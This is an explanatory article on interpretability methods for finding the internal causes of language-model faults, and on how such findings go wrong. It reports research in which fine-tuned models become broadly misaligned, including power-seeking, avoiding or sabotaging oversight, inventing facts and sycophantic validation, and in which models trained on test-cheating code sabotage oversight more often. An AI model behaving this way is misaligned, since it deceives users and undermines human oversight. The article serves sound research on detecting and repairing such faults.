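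### When the estimate fails

Assuming a nearly constant slope gives a badly wrong estimate when the latent's effect has levelled off. Suppose the model passes a latent's value $x$ through the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $x$ is 6 on this prompt and usually 0. At 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated effect of resetting the latent is a drop of only 0.015. The actual drop is from 0.998 to 0.5. A decisive latent could therefore be left out of the top 100. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values, which reduces this error but takes more computation.

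The estimate can also be too high. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, applies a similar score to a single base model and reports that the score works well for selecting candidates but overpredicts the effect of larger changes.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also simplify how a latent's activity is computed. An SAE normally uses an encoder, which can set the activity to exactly zero. They use the product $a \cdot d$ instead, so if two latents have similar directions, each gets some credit for the other's contribution. This probably matters in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their sarcasm latents resemble one another much more than random ones do.

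Because of these errors, a latent with a high score still needs to be tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this separately, by steering. They subtracted a latent from the misaligned model to see whether it behaved better, or added the latent to a well-behaved model to see whether it behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers.

### Two faults and one latent

The first model they studied had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of its answers. Many of the top latents looked relevant, with output directions closest to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second model sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and for this one they used the 148 pairs mentioned earlier. In both cases, many of the top 100 latents changed the behaviour when used for steering.

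To find out whether attribution improves on model diffing, the researchers also listed the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. For both faults, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour, and its latents had a larger average effect. The researchers expect this advantage to grow when a model has learned many things at once, because most differences in activity would then be unrelated to the fault, but they did not test this.

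They also steered with random latents. Pushing activations in any direction can disturb a model, so an effect is informative only if it is larger than what a random latent typically produces. With 100 latents on each list, a few may exceed that level by chance, so the latents with the largest effects need a stricter test than one chosen in advance would.

Most surprisingly, the same latent had the highest attribution score for both faults. It also had the strongest effect of any latent on either list in making the well-behaved model worse, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. It is most active on heated political argument, and the words closest to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Turning it up made the model write aggressive and incendiary text, and the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

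This may mean the two faults share an internal cause. But the latent could also control how extreme the model's writing is in general, and turning it up might then produce many kinds of bad answers, including some that neither model was prone to. We can't distinguish between these possibilities using the figures of 53% and 40%, because they come from adding the latent to a model without the fault. The attribution scores are better evidence that the faulty models used the latent, but they are estimates.

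### A specific cause or a general control

One way to tell the difference is to steer with a latent and grade many behaviours instead of one. Wang and colleagues did this for their ten latents. The table shows the percentage of bad answers on several tests for GPT-4o steered with two of these latents, and for a copy of the model trained on obviously wrong health advice. Ordinary GPT-4o scored 0% or 1% on every test.

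| Behaviour | Steered with "toxic persona" | Steered with "sarcasm/satire" | Trained on wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 68 | 78 | 67 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 96 |
| Avoiding oversight | 31 | 40 | 17 |
| Inventing facts | 16 | 81 | 100 |
| Getting facts wrong | 0 | 22 | 84 |

The "toxic persona" latent affects much more than one behaviour, but it has no effect on factual accuracy, even though the health model learned to give inaccurate answers. So it is a better candidate for explaining why the fault spread to other subjects than why the model gave wrong health advice in the first place. None of the ten latents reproduces the behaviour of any fine-tuned model across all the tests. Wang and colleagues think a deeper investigation, perhaps at the level of circuits, may be needed to show how the latents work together.

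They also tried the method on a less obvious fault. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat on the tests meant to check them. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 misalignment questions, but it confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a model trained on honest solutions. It also sabotaged human oversight about twice as often. Using model diffing, they found a latent for deception, which was the second-best at raising the rate of answering without the required tools, and one for descriptions of crimes, which was the best at raising the rate of sabotage. These labels fit the faults much better than "provocative" fits undesirable validation. But each latent also raised the other rate and the rate of invented facts, so even a latent with a fitting label was not specific to one behaviour.

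Latents that repair a fault can be just as unspecific. Among the latents whose activity had fallen most after bad-advice training, OpenAI found one that, when turned up, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model it tried. This latent, which OpenAI called the "assistant persona", is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns and on instructional texts that read somewhat like ChatGPT. Turning it up seems to restore the model's normal manner, whatever the training changed. Another of the ten most effective latents was for grief-filled announcements, and its reduced activity is not a plausible explanation for why GPT-4o became malicious.

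OpenAI distinguishes between latents that drive misalignment and those that protect against it. The "misaligned persona" latents can push models both towards and away from bad behaviour, while many of the protective ones work mainly in one direction. This distinction is useful, but a latent that drives misalignment may still be a general control that the behaviour depends on, rather than its specific cause. Similarly, cutting the power to a house stops a faulty kettle from sparking, and restoring it starts the sparking again, but this only shows that the kettle needs electricity, not where the fault is.

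### Latents, averaged directions and words

All of this work uses SAE latents as the candidate causes. But an investigator can put any direction in place of $d$ in the attribution formula, so the choice of unit has to depend on what each kind adds.

An alternative to using SAE latents is to compute a single direction from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the average difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in many different misaligned models. They used the same method to find separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. The method doesn't need an SAE, and it can use the pairs of good and bad answers collected for latent attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing latents but did not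 compare latents with a direction of this kind.

Latents do have an advantage when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. Investigators can read the texts that activate each latent, which is how OpenAI arrived at the idea that training on bad advice brings out the persona of a villain or a satirist. An averaged direction combines everything that distinguishes the bad answers from the good ones, with no description of what it contains. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. They are reporting their experience, not a measured comparison, but the claim is plausible for the stage of looking for hypotheses. When they ranked the latents by activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test questions, "toxic persona" and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. They still had to know which behaviour to grade in the steering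 tests.

However, the engineer must train a large second network, which reproduces the activations only approximately. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique of the field published at Stanford, criticises training SAEs as more art than science.

Activation readers describe a model's internal state in words, without a dictionary of latents. For example, an activation reader might describe the state of OpenAI's second model as "the user is angry and wants support". That would be a helpful hypothesis, but researchers can't subtract a sentence from an activation, so they would still need a direction or a component to intervene on to test it.

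### The dispute over neurons

Researchers can study a model's own neurons without a second network. They had mostly given up on reading neurons one by one, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that this was a mistake, because most neurons in modern models have one main job and researchers can study the network directly instead of first untangling it with an SAE.

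Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He and his colleagues presented it in 2020 as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape they share. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

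Cammarata argues that other neurons branch out as they learn. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw it only at the end of training, such a neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a similar case from the essay, a neuron that responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in both.

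In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one comes from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a stricter or looser definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure much more.

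Cammarata says much the same. He notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher reactions: Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Goodfire sells debugging tools, so it has a commercial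 interest in the claim that models are legible.

*Signal in the Noise* reports that features with unrelated meanings interfere with each other inside models, which is hard to reconcile with a network that is clean throughout. But the interference isn't random. The researchers found patterns in it that two small models shared, and used them to shift the behaviour of much larger models in predictable ways. This gives some support to Cammarata's view that whatever shares a neuron does so for a reason, even if the reason isn't a concept that people would recognise.

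Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't really conflict. Researchers can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Nanda illustrates this with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects, firing together with one for socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. Accurate labels for the two neurons would reveal nothing about the plan. Cammarata would reply that as researchers understand more of the network, they can rule out more of what the rest could be doing, so understanding the whole may turn out to be easier than understanding only the part they care about.

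For debugging, legible neurons would mainly remove the need for an SAE and avoid its approximation errors. The engineer would still have to find which neurons the fault depends on and check this by intervening. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* offers early evidence on how well this might work. It found small sets of neurons with large, reproducible effects on the output, which held up against random controls. But the neurons often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, and few stood for a clear concept. Changing a single token could also switch whether the model engaged with a request, which the paper treats as evidence of control, not as an explanation of unsafe intent.

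## How false discoveries arise

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted what the photographs showed, because it tested very many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about neural networks. Researchers have applied probes, SAEs, circuit searches and other methods to networks with random weights and still obtained plausible explanations. For example, a probe on a version of the language model BERT with random weights can tell whether a film review is positive with better-than-chance accuracy. If an engineer would get much the same result from a network that had learned nothing, that result is not evidence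 about the fault in her own model.

The paper distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong. Estimation error means the finding depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings the researcher happened to use. Misspecification means the researcher is looking for a kind of explanation that doesn't fit the network, so even the best explanation of that kind is poor. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Finally, a researcher may measure one thing and make a claim about another. These failures need different remedies. For example, more data reduces estimation error but doesn't resolve non-identifiability.

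### Estimation error

The problem in the salmon study is worse for an engineer with a large SAE. Suppose she tests each of 73,728 latents for a correlation with a fault and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if no latent is related to the fault, she should expect about 3,700 false positives. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a latent passes only if its result would occur by chance less than once in about 1.5 million tries.

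That correction doesn't help if the result depends on the wording of the prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this for TopK SAEs, which score every latent on each activation and keep only the $k$ highest. They paraphrased texts on which a latent was active and checked whether it was still active. For rare latents in GPT-2 (active between 0.5% and 5% of the time), the share that stayed active fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$. Latents that were active at least half the time nearly always stayed active.

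The instability arises at the cutoff between active and inactive latents. A larger $k$ puts this cutoff where many latents have almost the same score, so a slight change in the activation can reorder them. Active latents nearest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations improved as $k$ grew, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would have led to the least stable latents. Some of the dropouts may be legitimate, since a latent can respond to a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. But unusual faults may well depend on rare latents, and an engineer who lists the latents active on one set of complaints could get a rather different list from the same complaints reworded.

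Circuit searches have a similar weakness, because many of them also rank components on a sample of prompts and keep the ones above a cutoff. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that circuits vary with minor experimental choices. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with a different random seed, a different half of the prompts and a set of paraphrases. If different latents or heads rank highest each time, the first list was probably due to chance.

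This check requires some judgement about which prompts trigger the same fault. Chen and colleagues' top heads changed under "Are you sure?", which could mean that the method is unstable or that it correctly distinguished two kinds of sycophancy.

### Misspecification

Many analyses end by ranking a model's components, and one component will rank first even if none matters much more than the rest. Suppose a model's sycophancy depends on 500 latents, each of which contributes a little. An engineer who looks for the latent responsible will find one that contributes slightly more than the others. Even if this ranking is accurate and she gets it every time she repeats the analysis, "this latent causes the sycophancy" is a bad description of the model, because the other 499 latents account for most of the effect.

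To detect this, she has to measure how well the best explanation fits, and not only which explanation is best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, such as how the output would change if someone ablated a certain head. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of explanations the analyst is willing to consider, $q$ a question, and $D$ a measure of how far the explanation's answer $S_e(q)$ is from the network's actual answer $N(q)$. The error that remains under the best explanation is

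$$\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(N(q),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where the average runs over the questions the analyst cares about. If this number is large, every explanation of the chosen kind is poor, and the analyst needs a different kind.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides rough evidence that a single latent may capture only part of a concept, contrary to the popular assumption that one latent stands for one concept. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that distinguished texts with a given concept from texts without it, such as positive and negative reviews. A classifier that used only the best latent was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the best five latents, it was right 85% of the time. Extra inputs usually help a classifier a little, but four more shouldn't add 13 percentage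 points if the best latent fully represented the concept. An engineer who ablates or steers only that latent will probably miss much of the concept.

The same SAE reproduced about 85% of the variance in the activations. If a fault depends on something in the other 15%, the engineer can't find it in the latents, however long they search. More data wouldn't have helped in the earlier example either, where attribution failed because a latent's effect had levelled off, and testing more prompts wouldn't have made that effect linear.

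The practical sign of misspecification is that the explanation predicts badly even on the prompts it came from. For instance, the engineer ablates everything on her list and most of the fault remains. But she would see the same result if her list were correct and the model had a second way of producing the fault.

### Non-identifiability

Imagine a model with two components, $A$ and $B$, that both detect when a user has named a wrong answer. Let $X$ be 1 if the user has done so and 0 otherwise. Each component copies $X$, and the model sides with the user ($Y=1$) if at least one of them is on:

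$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

Ablating either $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing, because the other is still on. If the engineer tests components one at a time, she will rule out both, although together they are the entire cause. Attribution fails too, because we can write the last equation as $Y = A + B - AB$, and the slope of $Y$ with respect to $A$ is $1-B$, which is zero whenever $B$ is on.

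*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this network (without the sycophancy) to show that searching for a circuit can also miss the correct one. The network behaves exactly as before whether we keep $A$ and ablate $B$, keep $B$ and ablate $A$, or keep both, so all three circuits have an error of zero. Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here this preference eliminates the pair, which is the correct description, and leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, no further preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

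More interventions can. Suppose the engineer switches on one component while the user has offered no opinion, and compares the model's behaviour with what each circuit predicts:

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary prompts | $A$ switched on, no opinion | $B$ switched on, no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | right | right | wrong |
| $B$ alone | right | wrong | right |
| $A$ and $B$ | right | right | right |

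The circuit with $B$ alone gives the wrong prediction when $A$ is switched on because it leaves out $A$'s influence, so only the circuit with both components remains.

Real networks can be harder to analyse than this toy network. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect", in which ablating an important component doesn't change the model's behaviour because other parts compensate. Both pathways in the toy network are always active, so an engineer could at least find them with a probe, but a backup pathway in a real network may be inactive until another component fails.

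Redundancy can be detected when ablating two latents together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But testing every pair among two million latents would take two trillion runs. Testing every pair on a shortlist of 100 takes only 4,950, but the shortlist may omit the backup latent, because rankings by activity or attribution are based on ordinary runs, in which the backup does nothing.

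*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls having more than one sufficient pathway overdetermination, which is a problem mainly for methods that intervene. Methods that only read activations suffer more from underspecification, where the data are consistent with too many explanations. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. SAEs assume this structure, so misspecification can't explain the result. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, a standard type of SAE, reproduced about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variance and found 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The SAEs had mostly found other directions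 that reproduced the activations about as well as is normally required.

The exception was the TopK SAE, which recovered 99.9% of the features in the easy version and 43% in the realistic one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active latents per activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This fits the general advice in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, and overdetermination by querying the network more.

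Nobody can count all the explanations that fit a large model's behaviour, but Méloux and colleagues did so for toy networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even after keeping only those that were both accurate and minimal. They also found many explanations when they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for places where the network might carry it out. Random networks had multiple explanations too.

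Causal abstraction is the approach that starts from an algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm, say "find the user's answer, then copy it", and trains a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The map is good if swapping the matching activations between two runs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in general, existing causal abstraction methods can fit an explanation to a random network. With a flexible enough map, a match no longer shows that the network follows the algorithm, because the map itself can do the computation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out a warning sign in Sutter and colleagues' results. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned the task itself.

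### Measuring something other than the claim

An early warning came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that are supposed to have mattered most to an image-recognition network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones and found that some of these maps still looked plausible. A map that mostly traces the outline of a dog will look sensible whatever the network computes, because the viewer can see the dog in the picture. People were drawing conclusions about the network from how well the map matched the picture.

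Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with the labels of SAE latents. They took the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made random versions of each. In one version they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in another they restored the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on all of these models. A second language model then labelled 100 latents per SAE and used each label to judge whether the latent responds to marked words in a text.

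In the largest model, the labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained one. Heap and colleagues also checked that the test could produce low scores. They fed the trained model fresh random noise for every word, so that a word never had the same representation twice, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than in the large ones, which may be why an earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones.

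A random network can score well because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can then learn a latent that is active only on the word "goblin", which is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to and found a difference that did not show up in the scores. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

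The score measures how well a label predicts when a latent is active, but people have taken it as evidence that the model learned a concept. If the texts that activate a "flattery" latent most strongly all contain the word "brilliant", the latent may be responding to the word rather than to flattery. An engineer can test this with flattery that avoids the usual words and with sentences in which "brilliant" describes a light.

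### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues turned the experiment around, using trained language models but making part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active latent. The researchers made three crippled versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions are random and never change. Training affects only when the latents are active.
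- In the Frozen Encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training can adjust only the threshold at which it becomes active and the direction it adds.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random, and training can rotate each of them by at most 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction).

The main results look very damaging for SAEs, because the partly random ones scored about as well as fully trained ones on three tests. For interpretability, they scored 0.87 against 0.90, measured by how often another language model could tell from a latent's label whether the latent was active on a text. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when classifying texts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, in which researchers use latents to change one fact in the model while leaving related facts alone. For example,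 after the edit the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

However, no single version achieved all of these scores. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with the better of two ways of drawing the random weights for each version:

| SAE | Variance reproduced | Classification with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
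| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would preserve the other facts and so should score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.55, barely better than making no edit, and only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE.

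The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that rotates by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That might well be enough to edit a fact, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given feature. When they allowed a rotation of only 18 degrees, the editing score fell to 0.68, which is still fairly high, so the objection only weakens their result.

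The high interpretability scores may also reflect accurate labels. A Frozen Decoder uses a trained language model to learn when its latents should be active, so a latent may be active on texts that really do belong together, and a label describing those texts would be accurate. But it would be a mistake to infer from the label that adding the latent's direction will steer the model towards what the label describes.

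Fully training an SAE still has benefits. Over three random seeds, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than partly random ones in 41 of 60 comparisons on classification and editing, and in all 30 on the variance they reproduced. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their work establishes that a high score on these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. An engineer who relies on such a score should know what a partly random SAE would score on the same model.

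### Readers that fill in the gaps

When a probe finds nothing, it performs no better than guessing. An activation reader gives no such sign of failure, because it is a language model and will produce a fluent description of any activation, including one from a random network.

Part of the description may come from the reader model's own knowledge. Given an activation that represents the Eiffel Tower, it might add "Paris" even if the model under study hadn't inferred the city. When the reader can't interpret an activation, it may instead describe what was common in its training examples. A reader trained on many conversations with anxious users might then report anxiety where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes natural-language explanations as particularly prone to confabulation, because many plausible stories fit the same behaviour.

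Two comparisons would expose most of this. The engineer can give the reader an activation from a matched prompt that lacks the relevant content. If the reader still reports "the user thinks it is hydrogen" when the user has offered no opinion, the same report about the original prompt is weak evidence. She can also give a language model only the text of the prompt and ask it to guess what the studied model was representing. If the guess is as good as the reader's description, the activation may have contributed nothing. These comparisons can't prove that a description is true, but they can rule out the simplest ways a false one could seem true.

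### Patching that creates its own effect

Interventions can also produce false discoveries, although they are meant to avoid such problems by testing what the model uses. Patching a whole activation tests this reasonably well, apart from redundancy. To find which part of the activation carries a piece of information, researchers often train a direction. They copy only the activation's value along that direction from one run into another, and adjust the direction until the output changes as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction can change the output as intended even if the model never uses it.

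Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers, and that it is $a = (1, 0)$ when the user has given an opinion and $b = (-1, 0)$ when they haven't. The first number depends on the opinion, but no later part of the model uses it. Later parts do use the second number, but it is zero in both runs. If we copy the whole of $a$ into the run without the opinion, only the first number changes, so the output stays the same. This is the right result, because the model doesn't use this activation to respond to opinions.

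Now we patch only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The value of $a$ along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and that of $b$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$b + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The patch sets the second number to 1, a value it had in neither run, and this changes the output. The direction combines the first number, which carries the information but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output without carrying that information. Patching the direction makes the model behave as if the user had given an opinion, but it does so by activating a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use.

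Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in a task where a language model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They trained a direction in a layer that, according to earlier research, contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along that direction changed the answer as if the layer carried the positions of the names. The method can work, since they also found a direction elsewhere in the model that held up under further checks on the same task. They expect the illusion to be common in layers between two components that communicate.

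Other researchers dispute this interpretation. For example, the layer may really contain two representations of the names whose effects normally cancel, and the patch may disturb that balance. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. On either account, the layer as a whole isn't causing the behaviour, so an engineer who tried to repair it there would be working in the wrong place.

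Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to notice the problem without settling the dispute. They prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each part separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, at least for small changes. In the example, patching along $v$ moves the second number from 0 to 1, and patching along the other diagonal moves it from 0 to $-1$. These effects sum to zero, which is the effect of patching the whole activation. So whenever a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an effect in the opposite direction. A very large effect therefore doesn't show that the part isolates a concept especially cleanly, though people have read it that way.

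Such excesses are common in published work. On one benchmark, the usual method for learning directions scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to training, which typically rewards a direction for making the desired output more probable, with no penalty for overshooting. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they tried to switch the model's verdict on a film from "great" to "terrible" by changing its last activation before the output. The learned direction moved the verdict three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole review, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

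Earlier in the network, they also found learned directions that had an effect at places where patching the entire activation had no significant effect, much as in the example. Comparing the two is easy, because patching the entire activation requires no training. If patching the learned direction has a much larger effect than patching the entire activation at the same place, the engineer has probably found a way to control the model rather than the mechanism that produces the fault.

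*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies dormant pathways as a form of overdetermination because they give the output a second possible cause. They are also a case of measuring the wrong thing, since activating the pathway does change the output but the model doesn't ordinarily use that pathway to compute it. Google DeepMind's advice to validate findings by showing an effect on behaviour is therefore limited. Such an effect is good evidence that a pathway can control behaviour, but even a large effect doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses it.

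### Will better methods remove these faults?

These are largely defects of particular methods, which researchers can fix as they have fixed others. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training of their SAEs that keeps active latents ranked above the latents most likely to displace them when a text is paraphrased. This raised the survival of rare latents on new texts by almost 9 percentage points, with little loss in reconstruction. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess effect by changing one training objective.

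*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on probe complexity, cross-validation and random baselines, are ordinary statistical remedies that researchers have reinvented one method at a time. The dispute is partly about words, because adding a random baseline to a method improves both the method and the statistics.

Non-identifiability is a more serious problem for the reply. In the network with two pathways, $A$, $B$ and the pair all give the same results on ordinary runs, so no circuit search, however good, can tell from those runs which is correct. The engineer needs a different experiment. We know which one to run on the toy network because we built it. In a large model, a redundant pathway may work only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general procedure for finding the interventions that would distinguish it from the others.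 Interventions were themselves introduced as a better method, to overcome the limits of probes, and they brought the problem of redundancy with them.

Improvements in a method are also hard to detect. In the realistic version of the artificial test, TopK SAEs found about five times as many true features as the other types, yet all four types reproduced 71% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues could see the difference only because they had put the features there. An engineer working on a real model doesn't know its true features, so a better tool and a worse one might look the same.

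A researcher trying to stop a model from agreeing too readily with its users may not always need a unique explanation. If her evidence can't distinguish between component $A$, component $B$ and the pair as the cause, she can report that either component may be sufficient and test a repair that disables both. If either is sufficient but her tool identifies only $A$, she will disable only $A$ and the behavior will continue.

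## Testing a finding before acting on it

Suppose a company's billing chatbot sometimes agrees with customers who are wrong about what they owe. An engineer runs latent attribution on a set of these conversations, and the latent with the highest score is labelled "upset customer". Before suppressing it, she needs to know whether it contributes to the fault. She can test this in seven steps: state the claim, set test data aside, compare the finding with null models, correct for the number of candidates, intervene, repeat the experiment, and predict a case nobody has tried. The order matters because if she worded the claim after seeing the results, she could fit it to them.

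### The claim and the test data

The claim "this latent causes the problem" is too vague to test. A testable version is "When an upset customer writes in English and states a wrong amount, this latent's activity makes the current model at least 10 percentage points more likely to accept the amount." This version specifies the model, the inputs, the effect and its minimum size, so a smaller effect would count against it. It also allows for other causes, since a second latent might have the same effect.

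Next, the engineer splits her conversations in half before searching for latents. She uses one half for the search and saves the other for the test. Paraphrases of the same complaint have to go into the same half, or she would be testing on conversations she had practically seen. She also decides in advance how to grade the answers.

Without this division, she would overestimate the effect. The top latent of 100 probably ranks first partly by luck, and measuring its effect on the same conversations would count that luck as part of the effect. Neuroscientists had this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour that arose because the analyses weren't independent.

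### Comparing the finding with null models

The engineer might want to check whether the model detects that a customer is upset at all. She trains a probe that is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe trained the same way on a network with random weights might reach 78%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a Monte Carlo test for this. The engineer chooses a number $T$ that measures how strong the finding is, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it for the real network. She then builds $B$ null models, for instance by drawing new random weights $B$ times, and runs the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

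$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as strong as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, $p = 8/101 \approx 0.08$, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the real network. If training had made no difference to the result, the real network would be one more draw from the same distribution, and its chance of coming first among $B+1$ networks would be $1/(B+1)$. The test is therefore valid for any number of null models, but using fewer raises the lowest possible $p$, which is $1/21 \approx 0.048$ with 20 null models and $1/101 \approx 0.0099$ with 100.

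The same paper applies the test to the probe mentioned earlier that tells positive film reviews from negative ones in BERT. The researchers trained the probe at every layer, on activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test detected no difference between it and the probes on random networks at any layer. Random networks still treat each word consistently, so the average over a sentence probably reveals which words it contains, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of a negative review.

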